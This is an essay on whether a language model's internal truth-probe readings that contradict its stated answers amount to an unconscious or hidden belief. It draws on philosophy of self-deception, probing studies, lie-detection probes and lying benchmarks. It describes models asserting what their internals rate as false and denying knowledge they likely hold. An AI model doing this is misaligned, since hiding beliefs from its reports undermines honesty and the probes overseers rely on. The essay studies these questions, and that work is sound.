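# Inaccessibility to self-report as the mark of unconscious belief in language models

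## Sincere avowal, hidden belief and what a probe reads

A self-deceiver, because of a wish or an emotion, seems to hold on to a false belief despite contrary evidence, and may behave in ways that suggest some grasp of the truth. This is the minimal description in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006). Philosophers dispute almost everything beyond it, including whether the self-deceiver believes the false thing at all.

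Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes write that a statement is true when a classifier trained on the model's internal numbers rates it as false. Whether this mismatch means that the model has a divided mind depends partly on what counts as one. On one family of accounts, which philosophers first developed for people, a contrary belief divides the mind only if its holder cannot simply report it. Researchers have recently run many experiments on what models can report about their own internal states, and the question is whether those experiments can show that a belief is hidden in this way.

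### The puzzle, and Audi's way out

Self-deception is puzzling if we take the word "deception" literally. Someone who deceives another person into believing a statement p normally knows, or at least believes, that p is false. If the deceiver and the victim are the same person, that person believes p and also believes, at the same time, that p is false. Some writers have held that no mind could be in such a state. Mele (1997), in *Real self-deception*, calls this the static puzzle. A related puzzle is how anyone could carry out a plan to fool herself while knowing what the plan was.

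The static puzzle is not quite a contradiction, since a person can believe p and believe not-p without believing the conjunction of the two. Most philosophers have still wanted a solution, and Van Leeuwen (2013), in *Self-Deception*, sorts the proposals by what they change. Donald Davidson divided the mind to keep the conflicting beliefs apart, though critics objected that this makes self-deception resemble multiple personality. Mele gives up the hidden true belief and explains self-deception as motivated mishandling of the evidence. Robert Audi keeps the true belief and gives up the false one.

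Audi developed this account in *Self-deception, action, and will* (1982) and in several later papers. In outline, a person S is self-deceived about p when:

1. S unconsciously knows that not-p, or at least unconsciously and truly believes it;
2. S sincerely avows p, or has a disposition to avow it sincerely;
3. S has a want that helps to explain both why the belief that not-p is unconscious and why S avows p.

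An avowal is a first-person statement that expresses what the speaker believes and that she makes without consulting evidence about herself. People asked whether it is raining say "yes" because of the rain, without first studying their own behaviour to find out what they think. "Expresses" needs a loose reading here, because Audi's self-deceiver lacks the belief that her words express. Audi uses "express" in a similarly loose sense in a note in *Self-Deception and Practical Reasoning* (1989), where the speaker need not have the attitude she expresses.

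In *Can anosognosia vindicate traditionalism about self-deception?*, Porcher quotes at length Audi's 1982 example of Ann, a woman dying of cancer. Nobody has told Ann that her illness is terminal, and she has avoided letting her doctor give her a prognosis. But she knows about her long, steady decline, and she knows more medicine than most people. She talks of recovery and discusses her plans for the distant future, apparently in earnest. Yet she speaks with too little conviction, or too much, and depression or anxiety often follows.

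On Audi's account, Ann unconsciously believes that she is dying and sincerely avows that she will recover. The account also requires a want, which in her case is to live. Her avoidance of the prognosis suggests that she has the unconscious belief, because a patient with no inkling of the truth would have no particular reason to avoid the doctor. Van Leeuwen reports the same reasoning about a business owner who avoids her accountant, since she would not know whom to avoid unless she believed at some level that the business was failing.

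All this works only if a person can sincerely avow something without believing it. We ordinarily take sincere avowal to settle what someone believes, but Audi, in a short commentary printed alongside Mele's article, replies that it is a main element in believing, almost "virtual belief", but not the whole of it. Believing also shows in what a person does, and *The Puzzle of Self-Deception*, by Baghramian and Nicholson, quotes Audi's remark that the self-deceiver's avowal lacks the "full range of behavior that one would expect from a genuine belief". The self-deceiver's other behaviour fits the opposite belief, which justifies attributing that belief. So Ann sincerely avows a belief in recovery but shows little of the other behaviour that belief would involve.

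Conversely, a belief can guide a person's search without becoming a thought, let alone a statement, and this is quite ordinary. Kent Bach, another of Mele's commentators, points out that a person who believes she never leaves her glasses in kitchen appliances will not look for them in the refrigerator, even though she has no thought about refrigerators.

The view that a self-deceived subject sincerely avows p while unconsciously believing or knowing not-p can be called the *avowal-gap account*. Audi supports requiring this gap between avowal and belief with a case that lacks it. A man wants to believe that a plane crashed through mechanical failure, and he looks for people who agree. He meets Eva, who argues that it was a bomb and convinces him. Mechanical failure had in fact caused the crash. His wish set off the events that led to his error, and his evidence as a whole favours the view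 he has abandoned. But the evidence is complicated, Eva's argument was plausible, and he is settled in his opinion. Audi concludes that he is merely mistaken, not self-deceived, because there is no tension in him between sincerely saying one thing and knowing another.

Audi also argues that whether someone is self-deceived depends on the state they are in, not on how they got there, which matters for machines. Suppose a prankster writes a falsehood in his diary under a future date, by which time he will have forgotten writing it, and later reads it and believes it. He has caused his own deception, but Audi denies that he is self-deceived, because he may have ended up with an ordinary false belief. "If I am self-deceived, so is my perfect replica" at the moment of his creation, Audi writes, even though the replica has no past in which he could have deceived himself.

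That is slightly at odds with the requirement that a want *explain* the hidden belief. In the 1989 paper, Audi added that the want must explain it "non-waywardly", to exclude a person whose wish to have his brain manipulated leads a neuropsychologist to install the requisite beliefs, though he concedes that one could perhaps call this artificially induced self-deception. The natural way to reconcile the two ideas is to require only that the want affect the person now. The replica of Ann wants to live, and from the first instant that want keeps her from avowing her belief, however the want and the belief originated.

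Many philosophers think Audi has described something other than self-deception. Lynch (2012), in *On the “Tension” Inherent in Self-Deception*, argues that people who know the truth and wish to avoid it are escapists who aren't deceived about anything. Van Leeuwen objects that an avowal isn't enough to explain what self-deceivers do. The business owner takes out a loan on the strength of profits she says are coming, and people don't usually borrow money just to stay consistent with what they say. Baghramian and Nicholson raise the opposite worry, that the more a sincere avowal works and feels like a belief, the harder it is to say why it isn't one. On Eric Funkhouser's alternative view, the business owner believes that the firm will fail but falsely believes that she believes it will recover, which makes self-deception a failure of self-knowledge.

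The loan seems to me the kind of case Audi's account handles worst; but the dispute is over what deserves the name "self-deception".

Whatever we call this state, a speaker could sincerely say one thing while holding a contrary belief that they cannot voice. People who wonder about unconscious belief in models have this state in mind.

### Reading a model's activations

Researchers can't look for signs of hidden belief such as avoided doctor's appointments in a model, so they look inside it instead. A language model first breaks its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer recomputes the list for every token, mixing in information from the tokens before it, and after the last layer the model converts the result into probabilities for the next token. The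 numbers at each layer are the model's *activations*. One layer of a mid-sized model might hold 4,096 of them for the full stop after "Paris is the capital of France", and nobody can tell what they mean just by looking at them.

A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train to read one property from those numbers. To build one for truth, they collect statements that they know to be true or false, ideally in matched pairs: "Paris is the capital of France", "Paris is the capital of Italy". They run each statement through the model and save the activations at a chosen layer, usually at the last token. Call the saved list x. A linear probe multiplies every number in x by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant b, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

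P(true) = σ(w · x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here w is the list of weights. Training adjusts w and b until the probe's output is near 1 for true statements and near 0 for false ones, without changing the model. The researchers then test the probe on statements it was not trained on, preferably about a different subject, since a probe trained on capital cities may be useless on chemistry. If the probe still works, the activations contain a pattern from which one can tell whether a statement is true or false. This pattern is called a *probed truth representation*.

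A probe is trained on labels that people supplied, so an output of 0.05 is the probe's estimate, not the model's own degree of confidence. The probe may also have learned to detect something that merely correlated with truth in its training set, such as how common a sentence is on the web. And a pattern can be present in the activations without affecting what the model does. To test whether it has an effect, researchers have to alter the pattern and see whether the model's answers change.

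In an invented example, someone asks a model for the capital of Australia, and it answers that Sydney is the capital (p). Researchers take the activations at the end of that sentence. Their weighted sum is −2.9, so the probe puts the probability that p is true at about 0.05, which indicates not-p even though the model stated p. For "Canberra is the capital of Australia", the sum is 2.2 and the probability is 0.90.

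The model may believe that the capital is Canberra, but more ordinary explanations fit the same numbers. Models usually sample each token from the probabilities they have computed, and this one may have given the two cities nearly equal probability. It may have been instructed to play a quiz contestant who gets answers wrong. Or the probe may be responding to a familiar misconception, since people often write that Sydney is *not* the capital of Australia.

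*Cognitive Dissonance*, a 2023 paper by Kevin Liu and colleagues, found that most mismatches between probes and answers had mundane explanations. Often the probe was better calibrated on questions where the model was unsure. Later results give more support to the idea of hidden belief. In 2024 Hadas Orgad and colleagues found models that encoded the right answer but consistently generated a wrong one. In 2025 Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained linear probes that separated deceptive from honest responses with high accuracy on their test sets.

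### What would make the mismatch a divided mind

For the Sydney model to be in Ann's position, the contrary state has to be a belief. A pattern that a probe can read carries information, but a state can carry information and affect processing without being a belief. Philosophers call such a state *subdoxastic*. The state's other effects would be better evidence of belief. If the same model, asked to book a trip to the Australian parliament, bought a ticket to Canberra but went on writing that Sydney is the capital, that would be something like Ann's avoidance of her doctor. Even then the state might not be a belief, since defenders of Mele's approach argue that a mere suspicion of the truth can explain much of what self-deceivers do.

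The avowal also has to be sincere. A model that follows an instruction to give wrong answers has stated p without avowing it, and a contrary signal in its activations is no more mysterious than an actor's knowledge that he is not Hamlet. Sincerity is hard to establish in people, and harder in a model, because a model's statement may be neither sincere nor insincere, only a likely continuation of the text so far.

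Finally, an *unconscious belief* must be one that the subject has but cannot avow, though what "cannot" covers is disputed. If the user asks "Are you sure?" and the model replies that the capital is of course Canberra, the model was able to avow the belief and its first answer was a slip. This condition is the focus here because experiments with self-report might bear on it directly. It is independent of the other two, since a model could lie about a belief it was able to report, or be unable to report a state that was never a belief.

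Meeting all three conditions would not be enough to make a model self-deceived on Audi's account. Ann's belief stays unconscious because she wants to live. Unless some want plays the same part in the model, it would have only an unconscious belief. The rewards the model received in training would not supply that want. They might explain how the state arose, but Ann's replica has no such history and is self-deceived because of what she wants now.

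## What it takes for a belief to be unavailable to avowal

Suppose Ann's sister asks her whether she thinks she is dying, and Ann says no. Over the next year, Ann's therapist repeatedly points out that she avoids her prognosis and that her mood drops after each cheerful remark, until Ann agrees, "I must believe that I'm dying." She may now have avowed the belief, or only learned that she has it. Philosophers disagree about what counts as avowal, so anyone who wants to show that a model cannot avow a belief needs to know which criterion to test.

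### Having the ability, and using it

In 1999, the philosopher David Finkelstein proposed that someone's belief is conscious if she has the ability to express it simply by ascribing it to herself, and unconscious if she lacks that ability. To ascribe the belief is to say something of the form "I believe that I am dying". Anyone can say those words, so the definition depends on what "express" and "simply" mean. A woman who says "I believe it's raining" is normally telling you about the rain, but when Ann repeats the conclusion of her therapy, she is describing herself.

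If the Sydney model corrects itself when the user asks "Are you sure?", it presumably had the ability, and any belief it had about Canberra was conscious even while it was writing "Sydney". If it says "Sydney" again, it may still have had the ability, because an ability can go unused. The model might get the answer right in French, or after listing some Australian cities, and Finkelstein's criterion doesn't settle which of these successes would reveal an ability that the model had all along.

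Lee (2004), in *Finkelstein on the Distinction between Conscious and Unconscious Belief*, rejects the criterion as inadequate and requires actual self-ascription instead of the ability to self-ascribe. On Lee's proposal, a belief is conscious if its holder has ascribed it to himself without relying on evidence about his behaviour, and unconscious otherwise.

One advantage of the change is how it classifies tacit beliefs, which people take for granted without ever having thought about them, such as the one in Bach's example of the glasses and the refrigerator. Nearly everyone could ascribe that belief to herself if asked, so it is conscious under a criterion of ability, as are thousands of others she has never thought about. Under Lee's criterion, it is unconscious until she ascribes it to herself.

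The clause about evidence deals with Ann after therapy, who worked out her belief from her behaviour. In a note, Lee imagines someone so irrational that he keeps behaving as if P were true after realising that it is false. He might say, correctly, that he has a "crazy unconscious belief that P", and the belief would still be unconscious.

Lee's criterion is too broad for identifying divided minds, though. A belief about the refrigerator is unconscious in this sense, but it doesn't divide anyone's mind. If the Sydney model has a belief about Canberra and hasn't yet mentioned it, that belief is unconscious too, but so is nearly everything else the model believes, if it believes anything. The avowal-gap account requires a stronger condition, closer to the missing ability that Finkelstein describes.

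### Knowing about a belief without avowing it

In 1978 D. H. Mellor tied belief to action. On his theory, people's beliefs are among the states that explain what they do, and many of these states never become conscious. When a belief does become conscious, something further happens, which Mellor called assent. To assent to a proposition is to believe that one believes it.

This is a good reason to keep access out of the meaning of "belief". If believing something partly meant being able to report it, "unconscious belief" would be a contradiction, and Audi would be wrong about Ann whatever she did. Dogs and babies would also have no beliefs, at least not in the sense that adults do, though some philosophers accept that consequence. If access is left out, whether the holder of a given belief can report it is an open question that experiments can help answer. For the Sydney model, researchers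 would first look for behaviour that a belief about Canberra would explain, such as buying the ticket there, and then ask separately whether the model believes that it has this belief.

Mellor's theory of assent is less convincing, because a belief about one's own beliefs can itself be tacit. Before you read this sentence, you probably took it for granted that you believe giraffes are taller than cats, even though it had not occurred to you that you believe this.

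Richard Moran raised a more serious problem in 2001. He described a patient who becomes convinced, by her analyst's interpretations and the evidence, that she feels betrayed by someone in her past. When she considers whether that person did betray her, she concludes that he didn't, or she can't decide. She can truthfully say "I believe that he betrayed me" as a report on her own psychology, but she can't say "he betrayed me" and mean it. So she has a correct and fully explicit belief about her belief, but the original belief is still not conscious in the ordinary way.

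The patient's statement is a self-attribution, and an observer could have reached the same conclusion from the same evidence. An avowal doesn't rest on such evidence, and it also commits the speaker to the truth of what she believes. Moran argues that we can still say the patient has the belief even if she won't stand behind it, because her refusal to avow it is one piece of evidence about what she believes and has to be weighed against everything else she has said and done.

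Moran then supposes that the patient becomes so good at detecting her own beliefs that she can tell what they are without error and without evidence or inference. He thinks she would still lack ordinary self-knowledge, because she would in effect be reading a mind that happened to be hers.

A model could be in the same position. It might have privileged access to its own activations, meaning that it could learn facts about them that an observer with the same outside evidence could not. It might then accurately report that these activations represent Canberra as Australia's capital, while continuing to assert that the capital is Sydney. By Moran's standard, its belief about Canberra, if it had one, would still be unconscious. Conversely, a model that is very bad at detecting its own activations might still be able to avow what it believes, since people routinely avow beliefs without detecting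 any inner state.

### The same mark as evidence against belief

These philosophers use access to separate conscious beliefs from unconscious ones, whereas Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, uses it to separate beliefs from states that aren't beliefs.

After a few examples, a native speaker with no training in grammar can judge very consistently whether new sentences are grammatical, but she has no idea how she does it. Stich finds it plausible that some mechanism stores information about the grammar of her language and uses it to reach these judgments. But if a linguist read her one of the stored rules, she would not assent to it as she assents to things she believes. The stored rule is subdoxastic, even though it helps to cause her judgment, which is a belief.

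His second example comes from vision. Béla Julesz showed people two identical patterns of random black and white dots, one to each eye, and they saw no depth. When he moved a section of one pattern sideways, that section seemed to stand in front of the rest or behind it. Because the dots were random, nothing else in the picture could have indicated depth, so some part of the visual system must have measured the shift. The viewers knew nothing about that measurement and could report only that some of the dots looked nearer.

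Stich argues that these states lack access and *inferential integration*. Access means roughly that if you ask a normal adult who believes p whether p, she will say yes, provided she is cooperative and has no reason to deceive. Inferential integration means that a belief can combine with almost any other belief to produce new ones. Suppose you believe that if English has a certain rule, then the linguist Noam Chomsky is seriously mistaken. If you also believe that English has the rule, you will probably conclude that Chomsky is mistaken. But if the rule is only stored in your language system, you will conclude nothing about Chomsky. The rule affects how you understand sentences but has very little effect on the rest of your thinking.

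Models may likewise have linguistic knowledge that they cannot report. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) used questions about language to test whether models could access their own linguistic knowledge, and found that they failed to do so. Few people would infer from this that a model has unconscious beliefs about grammar.

Suppose researchers establish that nothing will get the Sydney model to say that the capital is Canberra, although a probe on its activations keeps indicating Canberra. A defender of the avowal-gap account can say that the model has the belief but can't avow it, so the belief is unconscious. A follower of Stich can take the same result as a sign that the pattern is like the stored grammar rule, and so isn't a belief at all. More failed prompts would not settle the disagreement, because both sides predict them. Inaccessibility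 alone therefore cannot show that a state is an unconscious belief.

Romdenh-Romluc (2007), in *Suppressed Belief*, gives a different reason for doubting that there is a hidden belief. The example is a woman who consciously believes that her parents love her and her brother equally, but who resents it when they buy him a birthday present and tries to undermine him when the family is together. Her psychiatrist might conclude that she has a suppressed belief that her parents favour her brother. Romdenh-Romluc thinks this belief could not be a stored item that an information-processing system uses to generate the resentment. Therapy aims to restore the patient's authority over the belief, so that she can give it up when her reasons show it to be false, and she could never have that authority over a component of such a system. Romdenh-Romluc suggests instead that the belief consists in habitual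 ways of perceiving and treating the brother.

If that is right, the Canberra pattern is ruled out, because it is such a component. But the argument seems to prove too much, since ordinary conscious beliefs presumably also depend on information processing in the brain, and people revise those beliefs for reasons all the time. Still, the argument suggests checking whether the pattern in a model changes when the model gets good evidence that it is wrong.

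Crane and Farkas (2022), in *The Limits of the Doxastic*, doubt that we need a second belief to explain why people act against what they profess. When visitors on a glass walkway over the Grand Canyon show signs of terror despite knowing that it is perfectly safe, philosophers often look for a hidden belief that it is dangerous. Crane and Farkas think an emotion or a preference explains the behaviour better in many such cases. For example, a professor who sincerely holds that the races are intellectually equal but invites only white students to her special meetings may just prefer their company. They also doubt that the unconscious mind divides neatly into beliefs and desires.

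A model's "Sydney" might have a similarly dull explanation, such as how often "Sydney" and "Australia" appear together in its training text. But the comparison is limited. A probe's output looks more like a belief than trembling on a walkway does, because it rates a particular statement as true or false, while the terror isn't obviously about any particular statement.

### What could break the tie

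Stich saw that unconscious beliefs in psychoanalysis seem to be an exception to his rule. Psychoanalysts suppose that some mechanism interferes with the ordinary route from believing something to saying it. Stich thinks we might be willing to call a state a belief if we had evidence that a mechanism was actively blocking access to it, but would be much more reluctant if the state was by nature inaccessible to awareness and report.

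Ann passes this test. Her wish to live stops her from avowing her belief that she is dying, and without that wish she would presumably tell people. When the rest of us fail to recite the rules of English grammar, nothing comparable is stopping us.

In a model, the most likely block is training that discourages certain answers. Kaiser and Enderby (2026), in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, wrote a hundred base questions with this in mind, such as whether the model has knowledge about how people can assemble firearms from parts. A model very likely has that knowledge, and its training plausibly gives it reason to deny it. If a block of this kind kept the Canberra pattern from producing the model's answer, the model should give that answer once the block is removed. Such a block is not a want, so it would not make the model self-deceived in Audi's sense,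 but it would help to show that the blocked state was a belief.

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) ask what makes a representation in a model belief-like. They give four conditions, each of which a representation can meet to varying degrees.

*Accuracy* requires the representation to be mostly right on questions where the model ought to have true beliefs. High accuracy on one dataset is not enough to establish this. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that did very well on their own datasets, which had sentences like "Paris is the capital of France" but no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. If a probe rates both "Sydney is the capital" and "Sydney is not the capital" as false, it is not measuring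 a belief about the capital of Australia.

*Coherence* requires the representation to be roughly consistent, to survive rewording, and to cover combined claims such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". Coherence isn't enough by itself, because properties other than truth can produce much the same pattern. One of Herrmann and Levinstein's examples is the property of being believed by most Westerners.

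*Uniformity* requires that researchers can read the representation the same way across subjects, so that a method that works on cities also works on arithmetic. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that this requirement is partly for researchers' convenience. A model could track truth differently for different kinds of statements, and weak evidence suggests that models do. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found cases where the direction that separates true from false seemed to differ between affirmative and negative statements about cities.

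*Use* requires the model to draw on the representation to work out what to write, as one draws on a belief. In an invented example, a model must choose an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple for a walk in the rain, and it picks the umbrella. Researchers then shift its activations so that "umbrellas help keep people dry" registers as false. If the model now picks the newspaper, it was probably using the representation.

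Accuracy and uniformity do little to separate beliefs from subdoxastic states. The measurement behind Julesz's floating dots is accurate, and it presumably works on any scene you look at. Coherence helps somewhat more, since it's hard to see how a stored grammar rule could combine with a fact about Proust. Use comes closest to what Stich meant by inferential integration, if the uses are varied. To choose the umbrella, the model has to combine a fact about umbrellas with the weather and the aim of staying dry.

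None of the four conditions involves reporting, so a representation could in principle meet them all and still be one the model can't avow. But a common test of use checks whether a representation affects what the model asserts about a statement, and a representation that passes is hardly cut off from avowal. Marks and Tegmark, for example, asked a model whether a statement was true or false, altered the supposed truth representation, and checked whether the probabilities of "True" and "False" changed.

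An unconscious belief would have to fail that test and pass others. For example, the Sydney model, working as a travel agent, might book its client into a hotel near the parliament in Canberra and expect to find the embassies there too, yet still write that Sydney is the capital. If researchers altered the Canberra pattern, the bookings should change but the statement about the capital should not. Herrmann and Levinstein doubted in 2024 that anyone could find a model's beliefs from its behaviour alone, partly because models did no long-term planning. Models now carry out long tasks as agents, which gives researchers much more behaviour to check.

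Kaiser and Enderby apply the four conditions to their own classifiers, which they use to check what models say about being sentient. They judge that the classifiers seem to meet accuracy and use, and that they partly meet coherence. As evidence, they mention that one classifier's outputs stayed stable when they told models to answer deceptively, and that the classifiers could catch models denying knowledge they very likely had. This is good evidence that a classifier isn't merely predicting the next word, but weaker evidence of use, since a pattern the classifier can read may have no effect on the model's answers.

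### Asking "do you believe it?"

Simply asking the model what it believes doesn't get very far, for reasons Gareth Evans had explained by 1982. If someone asks whether you think there will be a third world war, you consider the state of the world, not your own mind, just as you would if she had asked whether there *will* be one. Philosophers say the question about your belief is *transparent* to the question about the world.

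So when Ann's sister asks "Do you believe you'll recover?", Ann thinks about recovering and says yes, which only repeats her avowal with "I believe" in front of it. The Sydney model does much the same if it answers "Do you believe that Sydney is the capital?" by working out again whether Sydney is the capital. Its earlier answer is also in the text it is processing, which may well push it towards agreeing with itself. Its "yes" therefore doesn't show whether it also has a contrary belief. A reply of "no, it's Canberra" would show that such a belief is available to avowal.

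Moran allows that transparency can fail, as it does for the patient who feels betrayed. She can then only attribute the belief to herself. An experimenter could ask a model for such a self-attribution directly, for example by asking whether its activations currently represent "Canberra is the capital" as true. The model could not answer that question by thinking about Australia. If it answered correctly, it would be in the position of Moran's patient, who knows what she believes but cannot avow it.

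Asking someone about a belief can also change what they believe. Moran points out that a person stuck on a problem may be relying on a false assumption she has never noticed, and may drop it as soon as she notices it. Stich draws a similar lesson from Eckhard Hess, who showed men two almost identical photographs of a young woman, one with her pupils enlarged. The men found her more attractive in that one but generally couldn't point to any difference. Some might have noticed the pupils if asked about them, but Stich finds it more natural to say that the question would have led them to form a belief than that it would have uncovered one they already had. Similarly, a model that says "Canberra" on the second attempt may have only just worked out the answer.

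### Grades of "cannot"

How strong a claim "the model cannot avow it" makes depends on what researchers have tried. For the Sydney model, there are four grades:

1. *Not volunteered.* The model writes that Sydney is the capital, and nobody asks anything further.
2. *Denied when asked.* The user asks whether the capital is in fact Canberra, and the model says no.
3. *Denied under every prompt tried.* Researchers reword the question, translate it, approach it through related questions and let the model reason at length. It still says Sydney.
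4. *Absent even after training.* Researchers train the model to report states of this kind, and it still doesn't report this one.

A belief is "unconscious" in Lee's sense if the model simply doesn't volunteer it, whereas Mellor's sense requires the model to have no belief about that belief. Silence is poor evidence that the model lacks such a second-order belief. Denial when asked is better evidence, provided it is sincere.

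A standard way to discourage insincerity in people is to pay them for accuracy. Herrmann and Levinstein describe a rule under which someone announces a probability x for a statement and receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if it is true and 1 − x² dollars if it is false. Someone who privately gives "Sydney is the capital" a probability of 0.05 can expect about 95 cents if she announces 0.05 and about 14 cents if she announces 0.95, so a liar has a reason to stop lying. The money would have less effect on Ann, who isn't lying, and probably none on a model, which can't receive it and may not care about it.

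Finkelstein's criterion requires that the model be unable to avow the belief. Evidence for that would have to include, at least, denial under every prompt tried, and even then another prompt might elicit the avowal. Some ways of measuring belief rule out this grade by definition. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of whether models lie, counts a model as believing whatever its answers consistently indicate across related questions. That makes sense for catching a model that contradicts what it says elsewhere. But under this definition, a model that always answers "Sydney" believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia and cannot have a contrary belief, conscious or unconscious.

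Testing a belief by Moran's standard also requires a wide range of prompts, but only avowals count as evidence that the belief is accessible. If a prompt leads the model to say that its activations favour Canberra, but the model still asserts that the capital is Sydney, the belief remains unavailable in Moran's sense.

Audi's account requires a sincere denial when asked, but the outline of it doesn't specify whether a year of therapy or the perfect question could bring the belief out. If Ann broke down one evening and told her sister that she was dying, she could still have been self-deceived before then. So the avowal-gap account requires more than silence about a belief, but it doesn't obviously require that no prompt could elicit an avowal.

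The avowal-gap account does not need a state that the model cannot report even after training. Such a failure would be the best evidence of inaccessibility, but it would also suggest that the state is unreportable by nature, which for Stich counts against calling it a belief. Or it might mean only that the training was too short, since *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) found that faithful self-reports emerge much later in training than the behaviour they describe. The account would do better with a model that answers "Sydney" to every prompt, books the hotel in Canberra, and says "Canberra" as soon as researchers remove whatever was blocking that answer.

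## Human experiments that set a bodily signal against a sincere denial

In the 1970s two psychologists, Ruben Gur and Harold Sackeim, looked for hidden beliefs in people. They played students recordings of voices, including their own, and asked whose voice each one was. They also measured the students' galvanic skin response, a brief change in how well the skin conducts electricity as it sweats, which tends to accompany recognising a voice. Some students said a voice was someone else's while showing the skin response that normally goes with hearing oneself.

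The student's denial in the voice experiments is much like a model's answer, and the skin response is like a probe's output. In both cases, researchers attribute a belief based on a measurement that contradicts what the subject says, so the objections to the voice experiments also apply to probes.

### The voices on the tape

Gur and Sackeim (1979), in *Self-deception: A concept in search of a phenomenon*, proposed four conditions that are necessary and together sufficient for self-deception:

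1. The person holds two contradictory beliefs.
2. She holds them at the same time.
3. She is not aware of holding one of them.
4. Her unawareness of that belief is motivated.

These ask for more than Audi does, since a student could fit his account without believing her own denial.

The first experiment had 60 undergraduates. Gur and Sackeim concluded that when students misidentified a voice, they had still identified it correctly at some level of processing. Both obvious and disguised measures suggested that the students didn't know they had made mistakes, which is some evidence that the denials were sincere. The errors also correlated with signs of a motive.

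In the second experiment, with another 60 students, Gur and Sackeim tried to create the motive by arranging for some students to succeed at something beforehand and others to fail. The students who had failed missed their own voices more often, presumably because they were less keen to be confronted with themselves. Those who had succeeded made more mistakes about other people's voices.

Mele doubts that the skin response shows a belief. The students may have had only a subdoxastic sensitivity to their own voices, and the threshold for a bodily reaction may be lower than the threshold for even an unconscious belief. Suppose a student's brain gathers evidence that a voice is hers, on an invented scale from 0 to 1. Her skin responds at 0.3, but she forms the belief only at 0.6. If a recording reaches 0.4, she will sweat and sincerely deny that the voice is hers, without unconsciously believing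 that it is.

The threshold explanation works less well for the opposite mistake. If a student takes a stranger's voice for her own, the evidence has presumably passed the 0.6 threshold, and her skin should have responded long before that. Yet Gur and Sackeim held that a correct identification lay behind this mistake too. Mele would have to say that her answer came from something other than the evidence that drives the skin response, such as a guess or a wish. That is possible, and it still wouldn't make the skin response a belief, but it is no longer an explanation based on thresholds.

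Douglas and Gibbins ran a version of the experiment in 1983 with the voices of acquaintances and got similar results, though few people have a strong motive to hide from themselves that they are listening to an acquaintance. Mele adds that even if the skin response did indicate a belief, it might be the belief that the voice is familiar, which doesn't contradict the belief that the voice is someone else's. A probe has the same weakness if it responds to how familiar a statement is instead of whether it is true.

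Sackeim and Gur replied that this criticism contained a logical error and misrepresented their position. They argued that their case rested on the studies in which they had varied the motive, as well as on the mismatch between skin responses and spoken answers. Gibbins and Douglas (1985), in *Voice recognition and self-deception*, answered that those results also had plausible alternative explanations, so the burden of proof remained with Sackeim and Gur.

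Failure might simply make students more reluctant to say "that's me", and success might make them readier to say it. Students who had failed would then miss their own voices more often, and those who had succeeded would more often claim other people's, which is the pattern that Gur and Sackeim found. The motive would have changed how much evidence a student needs before she gives a particular answer, which doesn't require an unconscious belief.

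Still, the second experiment was the better idea. Stich thought we might call an inaccessible state a belief if something was actively blocking access to it, and an experimenter who can switch a motive on and off can look for such a block. The experimenter would have to show that the motive affects what students can say about a voice but leaves intact some other state that behaves like a belief. A skin response is weak evidence of this, because a student's belief that a voice is her own should affect more than her skin. If a student denied that a voice was hers but then asked the experimenter to erase that recording because the speaker sounded foolish, the case for a hidden belief would be much stronger.

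In 1988 Sackeim granted Mele's point that it is unclear whether the physiological responses demonstrate belief.

The skin response also poses a problem for a popular theory of why self-deception exists. The biologist Robert Trivers, who adopted Gur and Sackeim's definition, argued that natural selection favoured self-deception because people who know they are lying give themselves away with shifty eyes and sweaty palms. Mele points out that if an unconscious belief in the truth makes the skin respond, as Gur and Sackeim supposed, it could give people away too, so they would be safer without that belief.

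### Cold water and blindsight

In a study published in 1984, George Quattrone and Amos Tversky measured behaviour instead of sweat. They asked people to hold a forearm in circulating cold water until they could no longer stand it. They then told some of them that greater tolerance was a sign of a healthy heart, told others that lower tolerance was, and had everyone repeat the test. Many people's tolerance shifted in the direction they had been told was healthy. Most of them denied trying to shift it, and Quattrone and Tversky argued that many who denied it also believed, without being aware of it, that they had tried.

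Mele accepts that many participants did try and that most of the denials were sincere, but sees no need for the hidden belief. We can explain why someone keeps her arm in the water by her wish for a healthy heart and her belief that a longer time would be evidence of one. Adding a belief that she is *trying* to produce this evidence explains nothing more. People often don't recognise why they are doing something, and showing that they always recognise it unconsciously would take a separate argument.

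Mele still counts such people as self-deceived if their wish led them to believe falsely that they weren't trying. They wouldn't be self-deceived on the avowal-gap account, because they have no contrary belief to hide.

A referee of Mele's article suggested blindsight as a clearer case of contradictory beliefs. Some people who believe that they are blind do much better on certain visual tasks than they would by guessing. It is more natural to conclude that they can see without believing it than that they must also believe, at some level, that they can see. The second conclusion follows only if everyone who can see believes that they can, and blindsight is itself evidence against that assumption. Visual information affects these people's answers, just as information about a voice affected the students' skin, but neither effect is enough to show a belief that contradicts the person's denial.

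### Attitudes that were supposed to be unconscious

The voice experiments and the cold-water study show how hard it is to establish that a subject has a hidden belief. Research on prejudice shows that it is also easy to conclude wrongly that the subject can't report it.

Much of this research uses the Implicit Association Test (IAT), in which people sort faces and words as fast as they can with two keys. In one round, white faces share a key with pleasant words, and Black faces share the other key with unpleasant words. In another round the pairing is reversed. Researchers compare the average reaction times in the two rounds, t₁ and t₂, and divide the difference by the standard deviation s of the times:

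D = (t₂ − t₁) / s

Say someone averages 750 milliseconds in the first round and 850 in the second, with a standard deviation of 250. Her score is 0.4, which suggests a more positive reaction to white faces than to Black ones.

IAT scores correlate only weakly with what people say about their attitudes when asked directly, and for years many psychologists took this to mean that the test measured something unconscious. Gawronski (2019) traces many claims of unawareness to a truism about the method. People must be aware of an attitude to report it on a questionnaire, but not for the IAT to measure it, because the IAT doesn't involve asking them about it. This doesn't show that they are unaware of it. Probing a model doesn't involve asking it anything either, so finding a state with a probe is no evidence that the model couldn't have reported it.

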